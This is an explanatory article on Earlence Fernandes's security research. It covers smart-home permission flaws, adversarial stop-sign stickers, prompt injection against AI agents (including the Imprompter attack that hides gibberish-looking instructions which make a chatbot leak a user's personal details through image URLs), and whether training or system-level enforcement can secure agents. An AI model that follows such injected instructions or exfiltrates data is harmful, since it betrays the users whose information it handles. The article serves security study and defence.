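# Earlence Fernandes on Adversarial Examples, Prompt Injection and the Security of AI Agents

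## Who Earlence Fernandes is and what he argues

Earlence Fernandes is a computer security researcher at the University of California San Diego. He studies what attackers can do to new technologies, such as smart homes, image recognition and, more recently, AI agents. He and his co-authors argue that a determined attacker can fool a learned model, meaning a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. They say the system around the model must therefore limit the damage a fooled model can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper Fernandes wrote with colleagues from universities and companies, argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the rules outside it.

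Fernandes received his PhD from the University of Michigan in 2017. His adviser there was Atul Prakash, according to UC San Diego's short biography *Earlence Fernandes*, and Prakash also co-wrote much of the work described below. The 2018 paper on stop-sign stickers lists Fernandes at the University of Washington. He then spent three years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and moved to UC San Diego in 2022, according to the university's *Earlence Fernandes, PhD*. He is now an associate professor of computer science and engineering, as his UC San Diego directory entry shows. Both biographies give his old title, assistant professor.

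### Adversarial examples, agents and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer, or an answer the attacker chose. In a 2018 study that Fernandes co-wrote, a few stickers on a stop sign led an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. Every model also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a developer can estimate how often by testing it on typical ones. But that estimate is a poor guide to how the model will perform under attack, because an attacker searches for the inputs that fail.

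An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools such as a browser, email or a command line. For example, in October 2024 Alex Albert, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, posted a receipt for three pepperoni pizzas that the company's assistant, Claude, had ordered. An agent that goes wrong can spend money or send a file to a stranger, while a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer.

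Prompt injection is an attack in which text or images that an AI agent processes contain instructions that serve the attacker instead of the user. In a November 2024 interview, IT Brew's *How Earlence Fernandes finds the holes in today’s emerging tech*, Fernandes gave the hypothetical example of a website with something malicious embedded in it that takes control of Claude and "changes your pizza ...".

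The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the web page as one stream of text, so whoever writes the page can address the model directly. Developers can put markers around the page's contents and train the model to ignore any orders inside them, but whether it does so still depends on what it has learned. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer or the model's inner workings, only a page that the agent is likely to read. Injected instructions can do more harm than ordering extra pizzas. They can also lead an agent to send private data to the attacker, which security researchers call exfiltration. Fernandes and his colleagues got chatbots to do this in their 2024 Imprompter study.

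Prompt injection remains unsolved. In June 2026, at the industry event Infosecurity Europe, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### The smart-home study of 2016

Fernandes came to this position through research on smart homes. As a doctoral student, he and Prakash studied SmartThings with Jaeyeon Jung of Microsoft Research. SmartThings is a Samsung-owned platform that connects household locks, alarms and sensors. Outside developers could write small apps for it, which ran on the company's servers. For *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), the three researchers examined 499 of the 521 apps then in the store.

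Fernandes and his co-authors judged SmartThings against least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Its permission system grouped the commands and readings for each kind of device into bundles called capabilities, and an app had to request the capabilities it wanted. The researchers found two faults in this design.

One was that the bundles were too big. The capability for a door lock contained both "lock" and "unlock", so an app in the store meant only to lock the door automatically could also unlock it. To measure how common this was, the researchers compared the commands and readings each app had requested with those its code used. At least 276 apps, or 55%, had requested some they didn't use.

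The other fault was that when a user chose a device for an app, the app received every capability the device supported, whether or not it had requested them. An app that asked only for a lock's battery level could also operate the lock and set its PIN codes. The authors found that 213 apps, or 43%, gained unneeded capabilities in this way. An app could have both faults, so the two percentages cannot be added together. Both figures are conservative. When the analysis could not determine whether an app had excess capabilities, the authors counted it as not having the fault, and for the second figure they assumed that users owned the devices with the fewest capabilities.

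The excess access came from the platform, so careful programming would not have helped much. A developer who wanted only the "lock" command could not request it alone. Because 68 apps had already begun to use powers they never requested, any later tightening of permissions would break them.

The authors then built four attacks. The most telling used an app that posed as a battery monitor:

1. The user installs the app and lets it watch the battery in the door lock.
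2. The user later sets a new PIN code for the door.
3. The software that manages the lock announces the change in a message that contains the PIN in plain text.
4. The app, which may read every message from any device it can access, picks out the PIN and texts it to the attacker. SmartThings placed no limit on outgoing texts.

The other attacks planted a new PIN in a lock, switched off a "vacation mode" that makes an empty house look occupied, and set off a false carbon monoxide alarm.

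Fernandes and his coauthors asked 22 SmartThings users whether they would install such a battery monitor, without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested, 20 would have let the app monitor the door lock, and only three thought it could send door codes to a remote server. The group was small and the installation hypothetical, and the researchers themselves wanted a field study. Still, the participants were enthusiasts who ran 15 apps each on average, so one would expect them to recognize the risk better than most users.

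Opinion of the work was divided. The study by Fernandes and colleagues won a Distinguished Practical Paper Award at one of the field's main conferences, according to its publication page. The Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for both triumphs and embarrassments, nominated it for a less flattering prize and made fun of how much the attacks relied on trickery (*The 2016 Pwnie Nominee For Best Junk or Stunt Hack*, 2016). SmartThings said it had taken steps to address the flaws but played down the risk, SecurityWeek reported.

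The sceptics had a point about the attacks, since three of the four needed the victim to install a malicious app and the fourth needed the victim to click a link and log in. But the counts of excess permissions don't depend on tricking anyone. They cover ordinary apps that people could already download, and they show how much an attacker would gain by taking over any one of them.

### FlowFence: controlling where data goes

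Smaller bundles of permissions would have helped with the automatic lock, but not with an app that has a good reason to hold sensitive data and then misuses it. For example, an app might recognise faces at the front door, unlock it for the right people and notify the owner over the internet. It needs both the camera and the internet. A permission system can grant or refuse each of these, but once it has granted both, it cannot stop the app from sending the camera's pictures to a stranger.

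Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues (2016) built FlowFence, a system for this case. It required developers to declare in advance where each kind of data would go, and it blocked every other route. This is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by its source or sensitivity and restricts where the labelled data may travel.

In FlowFence, the developer splits the app in two. All code that touches sensitive data goes into modules that run in sandboxes, which are sealed compartments. When a module finishes, the rest of the app receives only a "handle", a reference that doesn't reveal the data's contents, type or size. It can pass the handle to another module, which opens it in its own sandbox, and the label carries over. To send anything out, a module has to use FlowFence's functions, which check the label and the destination against the declared routes. Camera data can go to the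 door lock but not to the internet, even though the app is allowed to use the internet for other things.

Fernandes and his co-authors called their system a reference monitor on data flows. A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every requested action against the security policy before the action runs. It does not need to determine whether an app is trustworthy, because every app faces the same check.

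The overhead was moderate. Adapting three existing apps increased their average length from 232 to 332 lines of code, and the face-recognition app took 4.9% longer to unlock the door. Three apps on one phone are weak evidence of whether developers in general would accept the extra work. The protection also had stated limits. It assumed that the platform's own software was sound, and it did not cover side channels, where data leaks indirectly, for example through timing.

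FlowFence's threat model is close to the one Fernandes and his co-authors now apply to agents. In 2016 the attacker controlled the app and the platform was trusted; in the 2026 position paper the model takes the place of the app. Fernandes also worked on least privilege in the years between, winning a Google award for a proposal to apply it to internet services, described in UC San Diego's *Two CSE/CNS Faculty Members Receive Google Research Scholar Awards*. A door app does the same job every day, so its developer can list the permitted routes beforehand. This is harder with an agent, which gets a new job with every request, so somebody has to decide each time what that job requires.

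### Judging risk by what an attacker would gain

The smart-home study showed that two commands that look like a matching pair can carry very different risks, a point Fernandes has kept using. Turning an oven off at the wrong moment leaves dinner uncooked, while turning it on may start a fire. Fernandes and his co-authors suggested grouping permissions by risk as well as by function, though they admitted that estimating risk is hard and that users struggle with long lists of fine-grained permissions.

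In an article about the study for The Conversation, Fernandes said he would not mind giving smart-home systems remote access to his own window shades or desk lamps. He was wary of doing so with door locks, fire alarms and ovens, because misuse of those could cause physical harm, but said better-designed systems might change his mind.

Eight years later he told IT Brew that he used only physical keys because he had broken into too many internet-connected locks. He was fine with a video doorbell because it will not let an attacker into the house, but he said a connected lock is "just asking for trouble". The doorbell may be just as easy to hack, and its camera could show a burglar when the family has gone out, but a hacked lock could let the burglar in. The owner controls the worst an attacker can do by deciding which devices to connect.

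The pizza order can be judged the same way. If the agent can only order food, a successful injection costs the user some money. It is far more serious if the agent can also read email or run commands on a company's servers, as agents increasingly can. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage grows as agents become more capable. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

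### Three views of what can secure an agent

People who accept all of this still disagree about where protection should come from. Some argue that better training can provide it. If a model learns to ignore injected instructions reliably enough, the remaining failures may be rare enough to accept, and users avoid the cost and inconvenience of strict controls outside the model. Fernandes and his co-authors grant that such training can stop many attacks.

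They think security must depend on enforcement outside the model. A robust model helps, but the protection should hold even when the model fails, just as a locked door should stay locked whatever a battery monitor does.

A bleaker view is that both training and confinement will fail once agents become capable enough. Training may leave gaps, and a very capable agent may find and exploit weaknesses in whatever is supposed to confine it. In the smart-home study, the attacker was a person outside the house who had to trick somebody into letting an app in, but here the attacker may be the agent itself.

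## Stickers on a stop sign and what they show about driverless cars

By 2017 researchers had many ways to fool an image classifier, a model that names what a cropped image shows. Most changed the image file, often too slightly for a person to notice. Such attacks are of limited use against a car, because someone who can edit the images inside its computer could probably also interfere with the brakes. A more realistic attacker has no access to the car but can put stickers on a road sign.

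### Why attacks on image files fail on real objects

Fernandes and Prakash were among the nine researchers who tried this. Their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), begins with why an attack computed on an image file tends to fail on a real object. As a car approaches a sign, the distance and angle change, and the light may change too. Digital attacks usually alter the whole picture, but a person with stickers controls only the surface of the sign, and the background shifts as the car moves. Changes too faint for a person to see may also be too faint for the camera to pick up. Printers also cannot produce every colour, and they get some of the others slightly wrong.

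### Robust Physical Perturbations

The authors called their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for a change to the sign, written δ, that makes a classifier *f* give a label *y\** of the attacker's choosing, such as "Speed Limit 45". The best δ is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

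The term on the left penalizes large changes. *M* is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that removes any change outside the patches where the stickers will go. The bars denote the size of the remaining change, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the other two terms, so a higher λ produces a fainter pattern.

The non-printability score (NPS) comes from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the printer can match the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. The score is the sum of these products, so it is high for patterns the printer would reproduce inaccurately.

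The last term makes the attack work from many positions. *J* is the loss, a number that falls as the classifier's output gets closer to the attacker's label, and the 𝔼 in front of it means an average over many views of the sign. Some views are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Others are photographs that were then cropped, brightened or distorted. *T* applies the same geometric changes to the stickers as to the sign, so if the sign is rotated in one view, the stickers rotate with it. A pattern that works only from straight ahead has a high average loss.

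Eykholt and colleagues ran the search twice. In the first pass the mask covered the whole sign, and they used a size penalty (the L1 norm) that favours large changes in a few places over small changes everywhere. The changes therefore gathered where the classifier was easiest to fool. For the second pass they put a smaller mask over those regions, shaped to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs and would probably ignore. They computed the pattern again with a different penalty (L2), printed it, cut it out and stuck it on a real stop sign.

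The search requires access to the classifier's internal parameters, which researchers call "white-box" access. Fernandes and his co-authors did not test the attack on a model whose parameters they lacked.

### What the stickers did

Fernandes and his co-authors built two road-sign classifiers to attack. They trained one on 17 common American signs, and it was 91% accurate on test images. They trained the other on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate.

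In the lab, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's label and labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the road test, they filmed with a smartphone mounted on a car, driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame. The table shows how often black and white stickers produced the attacker's label.

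| Classifier | Attacker's label | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The lab figures come from only 15 positions, so 80% means 12 out of 15. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The method also worked on other objects. Inception-v3, a standard classifier of everyday objects, classified a microwave with one sticker on it as a phone from nine of ten positions.

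A more serious weakness is that the authors cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the image as it had when they computed the attack. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label only 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave a label other than "Stop" in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which may be enough for an attacker.

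The drive-by figures are also rates per video frame, and a car would not normally act on a single frame. Eykholt and colleagues expected it to classify a frame every so often and take a majority vote. If the stickers fool 84.8% of frames and each frame is independent, a car that takes such a vote over five frames would get the sign wrong about 97% of the time. A car that stops if it recognises a stop sign in any of the five frames would miss it only about 44% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they are not really independent and neither figure is a forecast. But the same rate per frame can lead to very different error rates for the car, depending on how its software combines the frames.

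### The dispute over detectors

The cropping led to a dispute. A car's camera films a whole street, so the car needs a detector, which has to find the sign as well as name it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from an early version of the sticker study. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The detectors also found the signs in full-resolution videos supplied by Fernandes and his co-authors.

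Lu and colleagues argued that the classifiers had been unusually easy to fool. Cropping a picture tightly around the sign and resizing it removes most of the variation in distance and angle that the stickers were supposed to withstand. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and often draws it badly, so the stickers' position within the box varies. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which changing a few pixels can have a large effect.

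The same group had gone further in an earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), for which it printed its own altered signs and simulated a car driving past them with the YOLO detector running. By October 2017 Lu and colleagues were more cautious. They said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

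They were right about the stickers they tested, but Fernandes and his co-authors had computed those stickers to fool a classifier. The stickers' failure against a detector is weak evidence about what stickers computed for a detector could do.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then computed patterns to hide a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so hiding a sign means suppressing the "stop sign" label in all 1,805 boxes. They therefore changed the loss to the highest stop-sign probability in any box and searched for a pattern that lowered it. Early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. They also replaced the size penalty with one that favours smooth patterns, because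 blotchy ones stopped working at a distance.

The researchers tested stickers and a full-size printed poster that covered the sign. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

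The researchers had computed the patterns on YOLO v2 alone, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure transfer, the tendency of an attack computed on one model to work on another. The attacks transferred well indoors but poorly on the street, especially those using stickers. In preliminary tests, the researchers also tried the reverse, putting stickers on an office wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs that weren't there in 25% to 79% of frames.

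The reply showed that a physical object could fool a detector, which answered the objection as Lu and colleagues had put it. It left open whether such an object could fool a car. The videos began 30 feet from the sign, a distance a car covers in about a second at 20 mph, and the researchers tested the detector without the rest of a car's software. They also found that the attack could fail in poor light or at sharp angles, because the camera no longer captured the details of the pattern.

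### Light instead of stickers

Fernandes later helped develop an attack that leaves nothing on the object. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) lit objects with LEDs that flickered too fast for people to notice. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture row by row, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes. With the right stripes, a classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of photographs. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second and weakened in bright surroundings. The researchers had indoor uses in mind, such as a hacked light bulb that helps someone evade a smart camera, so the attack is a small threat to cars in daylight. Visible stripes may be a bigger threat. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that a pattern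 of black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

### Tests on commercial cars

For years almost nobody checked whether such attacks worked on cars that people could buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands, each with a camera that recognises road signs and shows them to the driver. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the detector version of RP2. They computed each attack on two public detectors and tried the results on every sign type the cars supported, for a total of 30 combinations.

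Twenty-eight of them failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks between academic models. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car. One of them was RP2, which hid the sign in all three runs, although its original paper had reported only 18.9% for stickers transferred outdoors. So a commercial system can be easier to fool than an academic one, but an attacker could not have known in advance which car would be vulnerable.

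Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from a car that remembers signs, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are *m* such moments and the attack works at each with probability *x*, it hides the sign with probability *x^m*. Making a fake sign appear takes only one success, so its probability is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. If *m* is 5 and *x* is 50%, an attack has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and about a 97% chance of making a fake one appear.

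When the researchers tested their rebuilt version of RP2 outdoors on the detector it was designed for, it hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It was almost perfect beyond 20 metres but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car with memory would very likely detect the sign eventually. Using a version of the calculation above to allow for memory, the researchers put the attack's success at 6.6%.

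That figure probably understates the danger. An attack counts as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it, but a car travelling at 30 mph that first recognises the sign from 10 metres away will reach it in about three quarters of a second, too soon to stop. Memory cannot be the whole explanation for the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it.

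Memory is also part of the system around the model, and Fernandes and his co-authors now say security should depend on that system. Here memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one, and a false stop sign could make a car brake in traffic. For a pair of attacks from one earlier paper, Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding a sign would succeed 12.4% of the time on models the attacker had not studied, and faking one 64.2% of the time.

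The tests were small. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in sunshine, and repeated each test three times. They did not try to make the car mistake one sign for another, as the original stop-sign attack did. They judged success by what the car displayed to its driver, so a successful attack only meant that a human driver missed a reminder. None of these experiments shows how often stickers would cause a driverless car to run a stop sign.

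### Signs that give instructions

Newer research vehicles and drones use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and answer in words. Because these models can read, an attacker can put instructions for them on a sign. This is a form of prompt injection, and it works on a robot the way the malicious web page works on an agent that orders pizza.

Simply holding up a sign often fails. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and correctly stopped for pedestrians although someone was holding a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the agent drove on. Their method automates the search for signs that work. A language model suggests short phrases, then suggests more based on which ones fooled the target. A second stage looks for the best combination of phrase and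 colours. The attacker must be able to query the target model and know its general instructions but, unlike in RP2, does not need its parameters.

The signs made the GPT-4o driving agent choose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time on pictures that weren't used in the search, compared with 2.1% without a sign. A drone looking for somewhere to land picked a crowded rooftop over an empty one 71.4% of the time. The signs succeeded in 51.3% of the driving tests on InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, but that figure seems to overstate their effect, because the model had already given the wrong answer in 33.1% of the tests with no sign present. Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle, where they succeeded at least 87% of the time. All of these were research systems, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

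Later studies suggest that the problem persists. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested models for wearable devices and found that current ones still struggle to tell text in the surroundings from what the user wants, and that injected text works better when it suits the scene. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers notices left on a counter or a wall for a household robot to read. Its success rates are an upper bound because the researchers gave the text directly to the language model instead of having it read through a camera.

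A driverless car can't defend against misleading text by ignoring all text, because it has to obey some signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited street scenes. The model mistakenly turned right because of an advertisement, and when told to drive forward, it continued past a "Road Closed" sign. Adding a framework that checks whether text is relevant corrected the turn. But the check also depends on interpreting the sign, so an attacker has a reason to try to fool it too.

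## Attacks on AI agents and whether training can stop them

Anyone nearby can read a sign that tells a robot to "Proceed", which is a drawback for the attacker. In October 2024, Fernandes and six colleagues showed in *Imprompter* (Fu, Li et al., 2024) that instructions to an AI agent don't have to be readable. They used a computer to search for text that looks like gibberish to a person but makes a chatbot give away the user's personal details.

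### Alice's cover letter

The paper's example is a job applicant called Alice, who wants help polishing a cover letter. She finds a ready-made prompt on a prompt-sharing website but cannot understand it. She pastes it, along with her letter, into LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. LeChat seems to return an empty reply, so Alice assumes the prompt does not work and tries another.

By then the attacker had Alice's name, phone number, email address and home city, and a note of the job. The prompt made the model pick these out of the conversation and write them into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. Chatbots often format their replies in Markdown, a notation that can tell the browser to fetch and display an image. When Alice's browser requested the image, it sent the whole address, including her details, to the attacker. The image was a single transparent pixel,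 so she saw nothing.

Nobody broke into Alice's computer or Mistral's servers. The attack needed private data and a way to send it out, and so did the battery monitor that texted door codes to a stranger in the smart-home study. Here the data was sent by displaying a picture, which many people would not think of as a way to send data.

Alice pasted the prompt herself, but Fu and colleagues point out that it could also reach an agent through a web page or an unsolicited email.

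### How it differs from other attacks

Most earlier prompt injections were handwritten instructions in plain language. A user who saw one would probably understand it, and a filter could look for typical phrases. The Imprompter attack has the same goal, but it uses an automated search to find wording that hides the prompt's purpose. Readers who know what Alice's prompt does can find hints of it in the text, but only in hindsight, according to the paper.

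A jailbreak is a different kind of attack, in which the user is the attacker instead of the victim. The user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, such as by getting it to explain how to build a phishing website. Earlier automated jailbreaks were easier than the attack on Alice, because they only had to make the model begin its answer with something like "Sure", after which it would usually continue by itself. The attack on Alice needed an exact command to a tool, where one wrong character can cause a failure. Part of the command also had to change for each victim, because people's personal details differ.

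To find such a prompt, the researchers scored each candidate by how likely the model was to respond with the command the attacker wanted, then kept altering the text to improve the score. They averaged each score over many sample conversations because an attacker cannot know what Alice will have typed. Similarly, the stop-sign study averaged over many views of a sign because an attacker cannot know where the car will be.

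The scoring requires the model's parameters, and Mistral had not said exactly which model ran LeChat. But it had released an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, and the researchers reasoned that the two were probably similar. They computed the prompt on the open model and then tried it on LeChat. This again relies on transfer, which tends to work when two models have learned to respond to text in similar ways. The attack is therefore limited to products whose model is similar enough to an open one.

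Several of the same researchers had started with images. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (2023), they altered images to make a model delete calendar events, book hotels or leak private conversations. The model produced a correctly written command about 98% of the time, and the altered images still looked much like the originals. Images are easier to work with than text because pixels can be changed slightly, while words have to be replaced entirely. They tested this attack on an open model in the laboratory, so it was weaker evidence about products that people used.

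### What the tests measured

Fu and colleagues tested the text attack on three agents: LeChat, the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, and an agent they built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. One version of the attack stole important words from the conversation, and the other stole personal details along with some context.

In local tests, the models produced a correct tool command at least 80% of the time. The attack's precision was also about 80%, meaning that about 80% of the leaked items were ones it was meant to take. Precision does not count the items an attack misses. The authors did not expect to get everything, and argued that leaking a fraction of someone's personal details was alarming enough.

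The paper's abstract reports "a nearly 80% success rate" on LeChat, but this figure is the precision of the personal details LeChat sent, not the share of attacks that worked. LeChat issued the command correctly and leaked something every time, though about a fifth of what it leaked was wrong. On the two commercial products, precision reached 70% for important words and 80% for personal details, much the same as in the laboratory.

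The Llama result is weaker evidence about transfer because the researchers built that agent on the same model they had used to compute the attack. They could not use Meta's own chatbot because its software removed every web address the model generated. They also repeated the image attack on a small Google model, PaliGemma-3B, but found no suitable commercial product to test it on.

### Mistral's fix

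The researchers reported the attack to Mistral in September 2024, and the company stopped LeChat from displaying images through Markdown, so users would see a placeholder and no request would go to the attacker's server. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024) that all chat interfaces should lock down such images.

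Mistral's fix did not change the model. The same prompt could still make it collect Alice's details and write them into a web address, but the browser would no longer fetch the picture. This is a system-level defence, which means that software outside the model enforces it regardless of what the model outputs. Meta's removal of web addresses had the same effect, but it also removed any harmless links the model generated.

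The fix blocks only one way for an attacker to get data out. If Mistral later gives the model a tool that opens web pages or sends email, an attacker can target that tool instead, and someone will have to restrict it too. A model that never followed injected instructions would not need a separate restriction for each tool, which is the main appeal of solving the problem by training.

### Closed models are not out of reach

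A vendor that keeps its model's parameters secret and releases no close relative may still be vulnerable to such attacks. *Fun-tuning* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025), by Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, including Fernandes, found that a service for customising Google's closed-weight Gemini models revealed enough to help an attacker compute prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a standard set of tests.

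Google did not comment on the technique itself, but told the news site Ars Technica that defending against this class of attack was an ongoing priority and that it had deployed numerous defences. Closing the weakness completely would mean restricting information and settings that developers use to check and adjust their customised models. Labunets and colleagues warned that such restrictions would make the service less useful, and perhaps not worth the expense of running. A vendor might accept some risk to keep such a feature, but then it can't rely on keeping the parameters secret to protect the model.

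### The case for training

A model-level defence here means any protection that depends on how a model behaves. The most direct kind is to train the model on many prompt injections and reward it for ignoring them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the fullest accounts of this approach. It describes automated attackers that repeatedly tried to make Gemini send a user's private information to a stranger and could use the result of each failed attack to improve the next. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks. It became considerably harder to fool than Gemini 2.0, without a significant loss of ability at ordinary tasks. The paper also reports that more capable models are not automatically safer.

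The figures that vendors published in 2026 make a stronger case. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in some of their tests.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, per attempt, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Security firm Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
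| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 5 from The Decoder, and OpenAI's from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The companies ran different attacks in different settings, so these figures should not be used to rank them. Comparisons within one test are more informative. In Gray Swan's test, attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to less than half that for Opus 5 about two months later. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found this more exciting than the model's other scores and called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

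Models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of injections hidden in material the agent reads. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it rewarded for finding successful attacks. Only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. The 3.77% in the table is more relevant to someone like Alice, because the attacker's instructions in that test arrived through material the model was processing.

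Supporters of training can also point out that people accept imperfect security elsewhere. Email filters miss some spam and banks fail to stop some fraud, but few people conclude that email and banking are unusable. If an injection succeeds only once in thousands of tries, an attacker may turn to an easier crime. Google DeepMind similarly said that no model was completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks much harder and more costly.

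### How much of this is training?

The rates for Opus 4.8 don't show the effect of training alone, because most of a customer's protection came from the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. Without them, nearly a third of the attempts against the browser agent succeeded. The safeguards reduced that to one in 200. The models also improved. VentureBeat reported that in the same comparison without safeguards, the rate was 50.7% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not then on general sale.

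Some safeguards are themselves learned models. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, a classifier could block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the result describes a combination of models. Adding a classifier may stop many attacks, because the attacker has to fool it as well as the main model, but the defence still relies on a model recognising the attack.

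Protection also varies with the task. VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### Why earlier defences failed

The case against relying on training starts with image classifiers. After researchers showed how easily small changes to an image could fool them, others proposed defences, and many reported good results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them made it hard to compute the gradient, which an attacker uses to find changes to the input that increase the model's error. This hindered existing attacks but left the underlying weakness in place. The three researchers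 designed new attacks for these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, was one of the two defences without this fault. It is the closest precedent for what Google did with Gemini, and it held up as its inventors had claimed. It made a real difference but did not come close to solving the problem. On a standard set of small colour images, the defended classifier was right only 47% of the time under attack.

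In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, including Fernandes, tested two prominent defences that train a language model to ignore instructions in the data it is given. The attackers could inspect the model's parameters. Neither defence gave the protection its developers had claimed, and the strongest attacks succeeded more than half the time.

Most people attacking a commercial product don't have its model's parameters, so this result doesn't mean they would do as well. But Imprompter showed that they may be able to use a related model instead, and Fun-tuning showed that they can get useful information even from a closed model. Testing a defence against an attacker with full access also shows whether it removes the weakness or only makes it harder to find.

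In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested a broader set of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the original tests had mainly measured resistance to known attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. Shi and colleagues had also found at Google that some defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse once the attacker could adapt.

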